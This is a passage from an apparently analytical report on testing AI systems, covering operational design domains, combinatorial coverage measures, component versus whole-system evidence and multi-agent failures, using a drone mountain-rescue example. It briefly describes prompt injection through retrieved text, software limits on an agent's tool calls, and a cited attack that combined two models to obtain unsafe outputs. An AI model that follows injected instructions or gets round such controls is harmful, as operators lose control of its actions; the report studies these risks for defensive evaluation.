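In the European Union the ODD is part of *type approval*, the certification of a vehicle design before manufacturers sell the vehicle. The European Commission defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. The manufacturer sets these conditions. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, road markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area.

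The vehicle has to detect when a condition of its ODD no longer holds and anticipate leaving the ODD. At the boundary it must perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop in the safest possible place, and warn any operator. It may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Testers must therefore check that the vehicle can recognise the limits its ODD describes. If the ODD limits snowfall, for example, the vehicle must be able to detect how hard it is snowing.

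In Europe, a robotaxi company chooses the weather its vehicles will operate in, but it has to defend that choice. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding guidance document, explains that the manufacturer must justify its operational design domain (ODD) to the approval authority and provide evidence for every location it includes. Adding a location means amending the approval, possibly after further tests. TNW's news article on the American robotaxi company, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, is therefore only half right in claiming that the weather envelope in Europe "is not a company judgement call".

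The tests don't have to cover every condition in the operational design domain, but the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in any untested condition that could occur. The authority must conduct or witness some physical tests, but it mostly checks the manufacturer's evidence.

Approving the driving system also leaves part of the mission unchecked. A robotaxi with an approved driving system can still strand its passengers if no one answers the remote assistance line. Ciuffo and colleagues note that national law may let local transport authorities require an operator to show that its service is safe as a whole.

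The rules are still changing, as is the role of the ODD in them. Under the small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, where the vehicle parks itself, and adds technical requirements for that use. The 2022 text confined valet parking to "predefined parking facilities". The amendment instead refers to parking within an ODD, which describes conditions rather than particular sites.

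### A narrow envelope or a broad one

A narrow envelope reduces testing. The European Commission waives any test scenario outside the vehicle's operational design domain, so a shuttle that never enters a motorway needs no motorway tests. But the system won't do some of the work its users want.

Waymo's move to Denver shows the tension between staying safe and completing the mission. According to TNW, Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the company's coldest city, gets less than five. Waymo said its cars stop safely when conditions deteriorate, but did not say whether they would drive in snow. A car that parks when snow starts falling may be safe, but it has not completed its passenger's trip.

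The drone team can estimate how much a narrow envelope would limit the drones' overall success. If the drones succeed in 95% of searches inside an envelope that covers 60% of winter calls, they complete the mission in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of all winter calls. Quoting only the 95% would mislead the rescue service, particularly as people are more likely to go missing in bad weather. The team therefore keeps night and snow in the envelope and accepts the extra testing. It excludes storms because the drones can't fly in them, and tells coordinators to send a ground party instead.

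It then defines each level in measurable terms. Dusk runs from sunset to the end of civil twilight. A degraded link delivers fewer than half the usual images per minute, and an interrupted one drops out for up to two minutes. Snow means falling snow with visibility of at least 500 metres. The drone or the coordinator must be able to tell during a search when conditions cross any of these limits, so that someone can act.

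The list of conditions should come from more than the service's own records. The European Commission describes both data-based and expert-based approaches to scenarios, and says that the values chosen for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in a database. The drone team's summer logs contain no record of ice, but mountain rescuers will know about it. They will also know about walkers who lie half buried in snow or under a silver emergency blanket, and who may look quite different from the people in summer clothes on whom the detector was trained.

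### Why agents need a different kind of envelope

Testers can describe much of what a car will meet by listing weather, road type and speed. A similar list covers less of what an AI agent will meet, because the agent decides during the task what to read and which tools to call. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that such agents weaken several assumptions behind those practices, including that testers can specify the inputs and connected tools in advance.

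In summer, the report-writing agent used only the drone's images and a map. In snow, it also starts to consult avalanche bulletins and old rescue reports. If its reports get worse, the team can't easily tell whether the snow degraded the images or the extra reading misled the agent, because both changed at once. Retrieved text can also contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its operator, and checking the text's format will not detect them. After release, someone may also connect a new tool that no test included.

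Conditions and tools alone don't define what the agent may do. In one military scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes two troop movements. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before an attack. A tester who sorted actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

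Their remedy is to narrow the claim and trust the agent only for one defined role in a stated context. The drone team lets its agent read the search order, the detections, the map and one weather service, and write one report. The agent may not alter coordinates, redirect a drone or contact the rescue party. Ordinary software checks each tool call and blocks any that are not permitted, so the limits do not depend on the model following its instructions. The team logs every source the agent reads and treats a new tool as a changed condition. The agent is somewhat less useful because it can no longer check whether a road is closed, but the team can now describe what it has tested.

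It is still uncertain how well this approach works. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred most of the difficulties from the properties of agents and of existing tests. They doubt that an envelope like the one used for driving transfers easily to military command, where an enemy works to create conditions that nobody declared. Mountain rescue has no such opponent, so a usable envelope is more plausible there. But restricting the agent's sources doesn't ensure that it will read them correctly.

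### How mistakes at this stage appear later

If the drone team had stopped the clock when the agent filed its report, the measured mission would not include the coordinator. A script could accept the reports during tests, and every test would pass. In the first winter exercise with 20 simultaneous searches, correct reports would sit unread until the ten minutes ran out, and engineers would probably first look for a delay in the software. The Department of Defense advises that human monitoring must remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom, which a quiet night with one search could cause.

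A person's contribution can also be lost because nobody wrote it down. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook explains that traditional operating concepts leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. If summer coordinators had corrected every report that put a walker in the middle of a lake, without recording that they did so, the summer success rate would include their corrections. A new winter crew that trusted the reports would get a lower rate from the same software.

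If a requirement is untestable, the team has to interpret it after the results are in. Suppose the specification says that the agent "shall write a clear report", and two assessors disagree about a third of the reports. The team then has to define "clear" when it already knows which definition would let the service pass. A testable requirement would be that a coordinator who has not seen the images can mark the position on a map within one minute, using only the report.

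A condition missing from the list may escape every test. Suppose the team had forgotten steep ground and held its winter trials on a snow-covered airfield. The position software takes the drone's height *h* above the take-off point and the angle *θ* at which the camera points below the horizontal, and places the walker at a distance

d = h / tan *θ*.

This is correct on flat ground. If the walker stands *Δ* metres higher than the take-off point, the true distance is (h − *Δ*) / tan *θ*, and the software puts the walker too far away by *Δ* / tan *θ*. With the camera at 45 degrees and the walker 40 metres up the slope, the error is 40 metres, twice the permitted limit. The team could run all 81 combinations on the airfield without seeing this error. On the mountain, the rescue party would go to the wrong place even though the detector found the walker, the link delivered the image and the agent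 copied the coordinates correctly. One flight over a hillside, with a volunteer at a surveyed position, would have exposed the fault.

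## Measuring how much of the new conditions the tests cover

The drone team has its list of conditions, but the winter is too short to test all 81 combinations, because each test flight needs a volunteer lying in the snow, a coordinator on shift and the right weather. The team therefore needs to know how much of the list a sample of flights covers. Some coverage measures count routes through the system, while others count combinations of conditions or stretches of a continuous scale, so the same tests can score 100% on one measure and 11% on another.

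### Paths and handovers

*Mission-path coverage* is the share of declared mission paths that the tests have run from end to end. The winter service has three such paths. Normally the drone sends its marked images at once. If the radio link drops out, the drone stores them and sends them later. The coordinator can also reject a report and order a second pass over the same ground. If the team has tested the first two paths but not the second pass, coverage is two out of three, or 67%.

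*Interface coverage* counts the handovers between neighbouring steps that the tests cover. The seven steps the team traced have six handovers between them, and a seventh passes the confirmed position to the rescue party. A desk exercise in which the agent writes reports from stored images and the coordinator checks them covers only one of the seven.

Both measures give full credit for a single success under easy conditions. They also depend on what the team counts as including a component. For example, US Space Command counted a system as included after verifying only the relevant application on it.

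A handover can also work with every value passed in the tests and fail with a new one. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a satellite whose sensor produces values that its off-the-shelf control software does not expect. The software may crash when the two are connected, even if each works alone. The drone team therefore records the range of values passed at each handover, as well as whether a message arrived.

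### Nine tests for 81 combinations

*Interaction coverage* counts combinations of factor levels. A test at night, in snow, over a degraded link and with one search under way exercises the pair "night and snow", the triple "night, snow and degraded link", and several others. If there are *k* factors with *v* levels each, the number of possible combinations of *t* values is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t*,

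where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. The drone team's four factors form six pairs of factors with nine value combinations each, or 54 pairs of values. They also form four groups of three factors with 27 value combinations each, or 108 triples.

Nine tests are enough to include all 54 pairs:

| Test | Light | Precipitation | Radio link | Simultaneous searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
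| 1 | Day | None | Full | 1 |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Degraded | 20 |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Interrupted | 5 |
| 4 | Dusk | None | Degraded | 5 |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Interrupted | 1 |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Full | 20 |
| 7 | Night | None | Interrupted | 20 |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Full | 5 |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Degraded | 1 |

Each test contains six pairs, and no pair occurs twice, so the nine tests cover 9 × 6 = 54 pairs. Testers call such a table a *covering array*. Changing one factor at a time from the summer conditions also takes nine tests, the baseline and eight changes, but it covers only 30 of the 54 pairs because no test combines two new levels. It does make failures easier to diagnose, because the team knows which factor it changed, whereas a failure in test 9 of the covering array could come from the dark, the snow, the link or some combination of them.

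The covering array covers only a third of the triples. Each of its nine tests contains four, so together they exercise 36 of the 108. Suppose that at night and in snow the detector marks many rocks as people. A coordinator with one search open can check each mark, but one with 20 open can't, so the fault appears only when night, snow and 20 searches occur together. Tests 6, 7 and 9 each contain only two of these conditions, so all three would pass. If a fault is equally likely to need any of the 108 triples, the nine tests have a one-in-three chance of exercising it. Covering every triple would take a larger array of 27 tests.

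An overall percentage can also hide a badly tested pair of factors. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a small test set for four yes-or-no factors. The set covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values (79%), but for one pair of factors it covers only two of the four. They recommend checking the lowest coverage for any pair of factors as well as the total.

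Experienced engineers who choose tests by judgement leave gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues measured nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft and found that they did not cover even all pairs of values. They also cite an analysis which found that hand-written tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered, on average, 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of combinations of six values.

Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues say that a covering array is guaranteed to detect failures caused by interactions among up to a chosen number of factors. The guarantee holds only if the combination causes the failure every time and the testers recognise the failure. An AI system that fails in one run out of five can easily pass the single run needed for coverage, so the team also needs to repeat tests within each condition.

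### How many factors does a failure need?

The tests leave out two thirds of the triples, and whether that matters depends on how many factors typically combine to cause a failure. Kuhn and colleagues cite a series of studies showing that one or two parameters cause most software bugs and failures, and that progressively fewer involve three or more. If the same is true of the drone service, its nine tests will expose most of its faults.

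Those studies examined ordinary software, which plausibly explains the pattern. Programmers write rules such as "if the link is down and the memory is full, delete the oldest image", and few rules mention more than two or three conditions. A neural network instead adds up many small influences, so several mild difficulties can together push it over a threshold. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when its score reaches 50. A walker in clear daylight scores 100, and dusk, falling snow and a half-buried body each lower the score by 20. With any two of these, the score is 60 and the detector still finds the walker. With all three, the score is 40 and the detector misses the walker, a fault that tests of every pair of conditions would not reveal.

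Most experiments with learned models have tested whether a model does worse on combinations that its training data lacked. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that coverage can be used to pick out test sets that are hard for a model. A slide presentation with the same title (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) summarises the finding that the model was more accurate on test images whose combinations had all occurred in training than on images with some new combination. This supports the use of coverage, but it doesn't show how many factors usually have to combine to make a model fail.

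Changing a single factor can be enough to cause a failure, as it was for D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers on pixelated images and for Singh and colleagues' agents after one assumption changed. But an experiment that changes only one factor can't reveal failures that need two or three changes together. Two runs of an agent with the same declared values may also differ in what the agent chose to read.

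A direct test would run a learned component on every combination of the declared levels and find the smallest set of values that triggers each failure. The drone team could do this for its detector with stored and simulated images, which cost far less than flights. Until it does, covering all pairs is a sensible minimum for the winter tests, but the team can't claim that doing so finds most of the faults.

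### Comparing the new setting with the old

The team also has a summer record, and it would like to know how much of the winter that record already covers. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for comparing two data sets in this way. Let *N* be the set of *t*-value combinations in the new setting and *O* the set in the old one. Their *set-difference combinatorial coverage* is

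SDCC_t = |*N* \ *O*| / |*N*|,

the share of combinations in the new setting that are absent from the old one. Unlike the other measures, it is better when it is low. A value of 0 means that the old data contain every new combination, and 1 means that they contain none.

Suppose the summer record includes every combination of day or dusk, dry weather or rain, any state of the link, and one or five searches. Night, snow and 20 searches are new. The record is missing three of the 12 single levels (25%), 24 of the 54 pairs (44%) and 64 of the 108 triples (59%). Because the same record gives all three percentages, a percentage means little unless the team also gives the number of factors in each combination.

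The task in the original experiment was to decide whether a 20-by-20-pixel satellite image of California contained an aeroplane. *ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with two of the same authors, reports that there were 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from the north. The only recorded fact about each image was its location, so the researchers computed 12 more properties, such as the average amount of red and the variation in brightness. They divided each property into three ranges and paired each range with the label "plane" or "no plane", which gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

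The northern images contained 67 of the pairs and the southern images 60, although the southern set was about twice as large. Eight of the 67 northern pairs did not occur in the southern images, a set difference of 12%. Only one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the northern images, a set difference of 2%. A model trained on southern images scored 98% on southern images and 92.19% on northern ones. A model trained on northern images showed no such drop when used on southern ones.

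So accuracy fell in the direction where more combinations were missing. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two regions, and many other differences between north and south could explain the drop. Average colours are also a poor guide to what a picture shows, since a photograph of a runway and one of a car park might have the same amounts of red, green and blue.

### Does the measure predict lost accuracy?

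Ahamed and colleagues then used the measure to choose extra training images. They selected northern images that contained combinations missing from the south, added them to the training set and trained three models for each setting. They compared the results with those from adding the same number of randomly chosen northern images.

| Extra images | Accuracy with selected images (%) | Accuracy with random images (%) |
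|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22 | 94.12 |
| 240 | 95.14 | 94.41 |
| 395 | 96.47 | 94.90 |
| 758 | 96.49 | 95.36 |
| 879 | 97.08 | 96.15 |

Accuracy was higher with the selected images in every row, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. However, the researchers removed the extra images from the northern test set each time. If the selected images were unusually hard, removing them left an easier test, and accuracy would have risen even if the model had learned nothing from them. Scoring both models on one fixed set of northern images would have shown whether the selected images improved the model.

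Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tested whether coverage can anticipate errors on six public data sets, including ones on wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each set. They then compared the combinations in the training data with those in the test examples each classifier got right, and with those in the examples it got wrong. The two groups of test examples differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors. The size of the difference depended heavily on the data set. Transforming the data first, so that examples of different classes lay further apart, widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, had no clear effect in five and narrowed it in three.

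This evidence is weaker than it seems. Cody and Freeman reversed the measure, counting the training combinations that were missing from the classifier's errors and from its correct answers. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one simply because it has fewer examples. When a classifier is right 90% of the time, it makes one ninth as many errors as correct answers, so more training combinations will be missing from the errors even if the errors occur at random. Group size could also explain why the difference grew as accuracy rose. And because the splits were random, the training and test examples came from the same conditions, so the study could not show what happens when conditions change.

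Lanus, Lee and Freeman's slides report a more careful design, using a set of satellite images of aircraft called RarePlanes. The researchers deliberately included particular conditions in training or left them out, then checked whether this affected performance. They found a statistically clear effect on the F1 score for the type of landscape (p = 0.0002), the hour of the day (p = 0.0012) and the image resolution (p = 0.0218). The effect was doubtful for the season (p = 0.0627), and they found none for the camera's viewing angle (p = 0.3729). The p-values don't give the size of any loss, but they indicate that some gaps in coverage affect a model and others don't. The coverage percentage alone isn't enough to tell which gaps matter.

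The drone team therefore can't use its 44% to predict how much worse, if at all, the winter service will perform. The list of the 24 missing pairs is more useful than the figure, because the team can see from it that every missing pair involves night, snow or 20 searches.

### Points in a continuous space

Wind and temperature don't divide into natural levels, so a boundary such as "below −5 °C" is partly arbitrary. Several measures avoid such boundaries by treating each test as a point in the space of possible conditions and calculating how well the points fill that space.

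Suppose the winter envelope runs from 0 to 10 metres per second of wind and from −20 to 0 °C, and the team has flown once at each corner of that rectangle. The *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Here it is the whole rectangle, so coverage measured this way is 100%, although nobody has flown in a moderate wind at −10 °C. Making that flight wouldn't change the score. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, note in two papers on aircraft collision avoidance that the hull ignores the density of points inside it and becomes hard to compute with many dimensions.

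A second approach draws a circle around each point, or a sphere in higher dimensions, and counts everything inside as covered. The result depends on the radius. If both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.3, the four circles have a combined area of 4 × π × 0.3² = 1.13, or 113% coverage. They actually fill only 28% of the envelope, because three quarters of each circle lies outside it. With half the radius, the formula gives 28% and the true share is 7%. With ten conditions instead of two, a sphere of radius 0.3 would fill about 0.0015% of the space, so almost any set of tests would seem to cover almost nothing.

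*Kernel density estimation* replaces each point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills together. For *n* tests in *d* dimensions, the estimated density at a point *x* is

f(*x*) = (1 / (*n* *b*^*d*)) Σ K((*x* − *x_i*) / *b*),

where *x_i* is a test, K is the shape of the hill and *b* its width. Low ground on the resulting map shows where to test next, which neither of the other methods does well, and Stefani and colleagues report that it copes better with many dimensions. But the width matters as much as the radius did. Wide hills at the four corners would merge and hide the empty middle. The choice of units matters too, because somebody has to decide how many degrees count as far apart as one metre per second.

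### Two million data points and 3% coverage

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers of AI for aircraft to show that their test data are complete and representative of the operating envelope, but it doesn't say how to measure either property. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to provide part of the missing method in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*.

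They studied two neural networks that help an aircraft avoid another one, the intruder. VCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and HCAS tells the pilot to turn. The team used 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters it had run earlier for other purposes. Each simulation began about 55 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The input space included only the numbers the networks receive, such as the distance to the intruder, and not weather or other surroundings. The team held some inputs constant, including the intruder's climb rate, and left out the previous instruction to the pilot.

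For each remaining input, the researchers chose a target distribution, the proportions in which test data should fall across the range. They had no suitable records of real flights, so they relied on expert judgement. They then divided each range into bins, usually 100, and calculated how many bins contained any data and how closely the data matched the target. For the match they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

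D = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)),

where P(*x*) is the target share of bin *x* and Q(*x*) the observed share. Perfect agreement gives 0. The team rated values below 0.15 as good or excellent and those of 0.5 or more as a failure, but these limits are its own and not the agency's.

| Network | Input | Declared range | Bins with data (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Relative altitude | ±2,800 ft | 89.65 | 1.0382 |
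| VCAS | Own climb rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 64.35 | 1.5507 |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | 0–40 s | 100 | 0.0002 |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | 0–56,000 ft | 100 | 0.0236 |
| HCAS | Bearing of intruder | ±180° | 99.41 | 1.1164 |
| HCAS | Relative heading | ±180° | 95.29 | 1.1599 |
| HCAS | Intruder speed | 845–868 ft/s | 100 | 0.0444 |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | 0–55 s | 100 | 0.0019 |

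Four of the eight inputs met the team's standard, which required data in every bin and a good match to the target. For relative altitude, the data reached almost 90% of the bins but matched the target poorly, because most encounters took place within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude while the target spread them across the whole range. The choice of target may partly explain the mismatch, since the researchers concede that dangerous encounters tend to occur at similar altitudes.

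The study also shows two problems with the chi-squared test, which regulators' guidance suggests for checking whether a difference between data and target could be due to chance. With nearly two million rows, the test rejected even the data for time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, but they are successive snapshots of far fewer encounters.

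To correct for sample size, the team added a second measure, Cramér's V. The altitude data had a V of 0.1682, which the team rated "good". By the paper's formula, a V that small would mean that the data could match the target exactly if fewer than a tenth of the points were moved to other bins. That is hard to reconcile with data crowded into the middle of the range. The published values of V look too low, so the KL divergence is safer to rely on.

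All these figures describe one input at a time. A companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), examines the inputs of VCAS together, using slightly different ranges. Dividing all five inputs into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations, which the team reduced to 192,000 by fixing the intruder's climb rate and the previous instruction. A data set of the same size, 1.97 million rows, covered 6,455 of these, or 3.36%.

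The researchers then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap of at most 533 feet in ten seconds. Since a gap of up to 100 feet counts as a near collision, they ignored altitude differences above 633 feet ten seconds before the closest approach. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The removed combinations included more than two thirds of those that the simulations had reached.

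Excluding what an aircraft can't physically do is sound, and better than excluding whatever seems unlikely. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is more doubtful. A faulty network might direct the lower aircraft, which is descending safely, to climb into the other's path, and the method would miss that fault. Fixing the previous instruction creates a similar problem, because a fault that appears only after a different instruction would go uncounted.

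Neither paper measures whether the networks gave the right instructions in the bins they reached. Stefani and colleagues say that one data point is enough to cover a bin and shows only that the simulation went there. They also point out that a network may respond quite differently to two inputs in the same bin. The second paper produces a list of the combinations still to be simulated. That list is practical for a team with a simulator, but its 74,415 entries would be useless to a team that has to send volunteers out in the snow.

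### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage measure compares the number of items tested with the number declared, so it leaves out any factor that nobody declared. The airfield trials that would have missed the error in the position software cover every pair, every triple and every complete combination of the factors on the drone team's list. If the team adds the slope of the ground as a fifth factor with two levels, flat and steep, there are 162 complete combinations. The same flights cover half of them and none of the 12 pairs that include steep ground.

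The team could not have told from the first score of 100% that a factor was missing. A second unlisted factor would have halved the true coverage again, as would a third, without changing the reported score. Random sampling helps only with factors that vary during testing. If the team flies over one valley for a month, its tests will include only that valley's slopes, rocks and trees, even if it picks the flight conditions at random from the declared levels.

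A team can meet a coverage target by shortening its list of conditions. Suppose it has tested every pair except the nine that include night, which is 45 of 54 pairs, or 83%. If it deletes night from the list, coverage rises to 100% without another flight. This is misleading unless the service also stops flying at night. The team therefore publishes the list beside the percentage, so that a mountain rescuer can see that ice is not on it.

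## Whether tests of the parts say anything about the whole

The drone team can test its person detector overnight on stored images from every declared condition, without sending a volunteer into the snow. It can also check the position software against surveyed points and have the agent write up old detections. If the team could predict from these results how the whole service would perform, it would need very few flights.

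Staged testing depends on inferring how the whole will behave from tests of its parts. Engineers test the smallest components, join them into subsystems, test those, and repeat the process one level up. In an example from Lanus and colleagues, a sensor, control software and an AI algorithm make up one satellite, which is then treated as a single component of a constellation. At each level, testers rely on the results from the level below and focus on what joining the components has added.

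According to Richard and colleagues, testers can infer how a system will behave from tests of its components only if two conditions hold. Each component must behave in the system as it did alone, or differ only by a limited amount that testers can trace to how they joined it. Testers must also know how the components interact, so that they can work out their combined behaviour.

Engineers conventionally try to meet both conditions by fixing each interface in advance. The drone's camera delivers an image file of a stated size, and a tester can supply thousands of such files. Between two language-model agents, the interface is text that one writes during the task and the other interprets, so a tester can only guess at the second agent's inputs until the first is running. Fixed interfaces can also fail. At the ground station that broke down on New Year's Eve 1999, every section of the repair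 had passed its own test, but two were incompatible.

### Four components at 98%

Suppose a search succeeds whenever the detector, the position software, the radio link and the agent all do their jobs, and each does so in 98% of searches inside the assembled service. For components with success rates *p_i*, the overall rate *S* must satisfy

1 − Σ(1 − *p_i*) ≤ *S* ≤ min *p_i*.

The service's success rate is at its lower limit, 92%, if no two components ever fail in the same search, because the four separate 2% losses then add up to 8%. It is at its upper limit, 98%, if all four fail in the same searches, perhaps because of heavy snow. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%.

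With only four components, the range is narrow enough to be useful. It widens quickly as the chain gets longer.

| Necessary components, each at 98% | Lowest overall rate (%) | Rate if failures are independent (%) | Highest overall rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92 | 92.2 | 98 |
| 10 | 80 | 81.7 | 98 |
| 50 | 0 | 36.4 | 98 |

An agent may take 50 steps in one task. Even if a developer shows that each step works 98% of the time, the agent could complete anywhere from none to nearly all of its tasks.

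Suppose each of the four drone components scored 98% in its own tests, but the assembled service succeeds in only 85% of searches. If each component still failed only 2% of the time, at least one would fail in at most 8% of searches, so the service should succeed in at least 92%. A lower rate suggests that at least one component does worse in the assembly than it did alone, or that the mission needs something the component tests omitted, such as outputs that agree with one another. The team must first rule out chance, because a service with a true success rate of 92% will succeed in 45 or fewer of 50 searches (90%) more than a third of the time.

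A component's success rate can fall when it is combined with others, even if the component itself hasn't changed. Suppose the team tested the agent on clean detections and it wrote a correct report 98% of the time. In snow, it receives a picture full of marked rocks in three searches out of ten, and it gets only 80% of those reports right. Its success rate within the service is then 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%. If the other three components still succeed 98% of the time, the whole service will succeed between 86.6% and 92.6% of the time.

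The 98% rate applied to one mix of inputs, so the team should report the agent's results separately for clean and cluttered pictures, then weight them by how often the detector produces each. The team can learn those proportions at a desk by feeding the detector's real output to the agent.

The team can also avoid the question of whether the components' successes depend on one another by counting each component's successes only among the searches in which every earlier component succeeded. Multiplying the four rates then gives the overall rate exactly. But the team can measure those rates only by running the assembled service, so they help explain a result and can't replace the exercise that produced it.

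### Backups that fail together

Dependence between failures matters much more when components back each other up. For example, a search might use two detectors that each miss 2% of walkers, and succeed if either one finds the walker. In 10,000 searches, the pair would miss about 4 walkers if the detectors fail independently, but 200 if they both miss the same ones.

Separate tests would give 98% for each detector whether or not the two miss the same walkers. To find out how much their misses overlap, the team has to run both on the same images and count how often the second detector finds a walker the first has missed. If it finds half of them, the pair together detects 99% of walkers. This test is easy to run, but it needs many images, because 1,000 pictures of walkers will contain only about 20 that the first detector misses.

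Richard and colleagues warn that fleets of agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, which tests of a single system can't reveal. They suggest buying from different suppliers, but a team should still measure shared failures, because two suppliers may have trained their detectors on the same summer photographs. By Hamre's account, the ground station's backup in 1999 similarly shared components with the main system.

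### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues make the fullest recent case against relying on component evidence in an August 2026 review, written under the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted an activity as a practice if the document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against which criterion. They then sorted the practices by eight aspects of performance, such as robustness and security, and by three stages, from component tests to monitoring in service.

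The group identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the practice's description stated or directly implied it. It then compared the assumptions with seven properties of agents, including lasting memory and the ability to delegate work. This produced eight assumptions, in four clusters, that the group considers weaker for agents.

| Cluster | What established tests assume | What weakens the assumption |
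|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe and classify the relevant behaviour | The agent combines its tools into new actions |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses what to read |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and services stays fixed | Tools or agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over |
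| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Component behaviour is a guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | Delegation increases the pace and the number of things to watch |

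The group used about a dozen interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, to help interpret the documents. It chose the interviewees through personal connections. It also used language models to help search the literature and organise the extracted data.

The figure of 240 measures how much documentation the group read. The group ran no experiments, so the figure does not show that 240 methods failed when tried on agents. Classified programmes and informal practice may also already cover some of the gaps. The review is therefore good evidence of the assumptions behind published methods, but much weaker evidence of how often those assumptions fail or how much harm results. Evidence on those two questions has to come from the experiments it cites, particularly those on composability.

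### New behaviour, contradictions and relayed errors

Richard and colleagues list four ways groups of agents can fail that component tests may not reveal. One is new joint behaviour, which testers can't trace to any single agent. Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that interaction can make existing failures more or less common. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents debated an answer and pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. A test of a single agent might record a correct answer that the group would later abandon.

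In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Because the attack was deliberate, the gap can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use, but it does show that low failure rates for separate models don't guarantee a low failure rate when someone uses them together.

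Agents can also produce outputs that are individually valid but contradict each other. In one of the review's military scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound, but the three assume different positions and timings. The same could happen to the rescue service if it added two more agents, one that picks the safest route from the northern car park and another that sends the nearest vehicle to the southern car park. Each agent would score 100% in its own test, but the rescuers would start from the wrong car park for their route.

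An error can also come to look more certain as agents pass it along. Suppose the detector mistakes a rock for a person and gives the detection a low confidence score. The report-writing agent leaves out the score and writes "one person, lying down", so the coordinator sees no sign of doubt and sends a rescue party. Richard and colleagues say that whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

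*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, shows why these failures are hard to trace. Faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so a log with no errors is poor evidence that a mission succeeded. When the researchers gave three other language models the final output and the correct answer, the models sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed. Saving the message at every handover, as the evaluators in South Korea did at their capture points, at least lets a person find where the system first reported the rock as a walker.

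### What 1,600 recorded runs contain

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1,600 runs from seven popular frameworks, which are ready-made programs for connecting agents. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. According to the paper's NeurIPS version, the group built its classification of failures from a close analysis of 150 runs with expert annotators. The annotators' agreement was high (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

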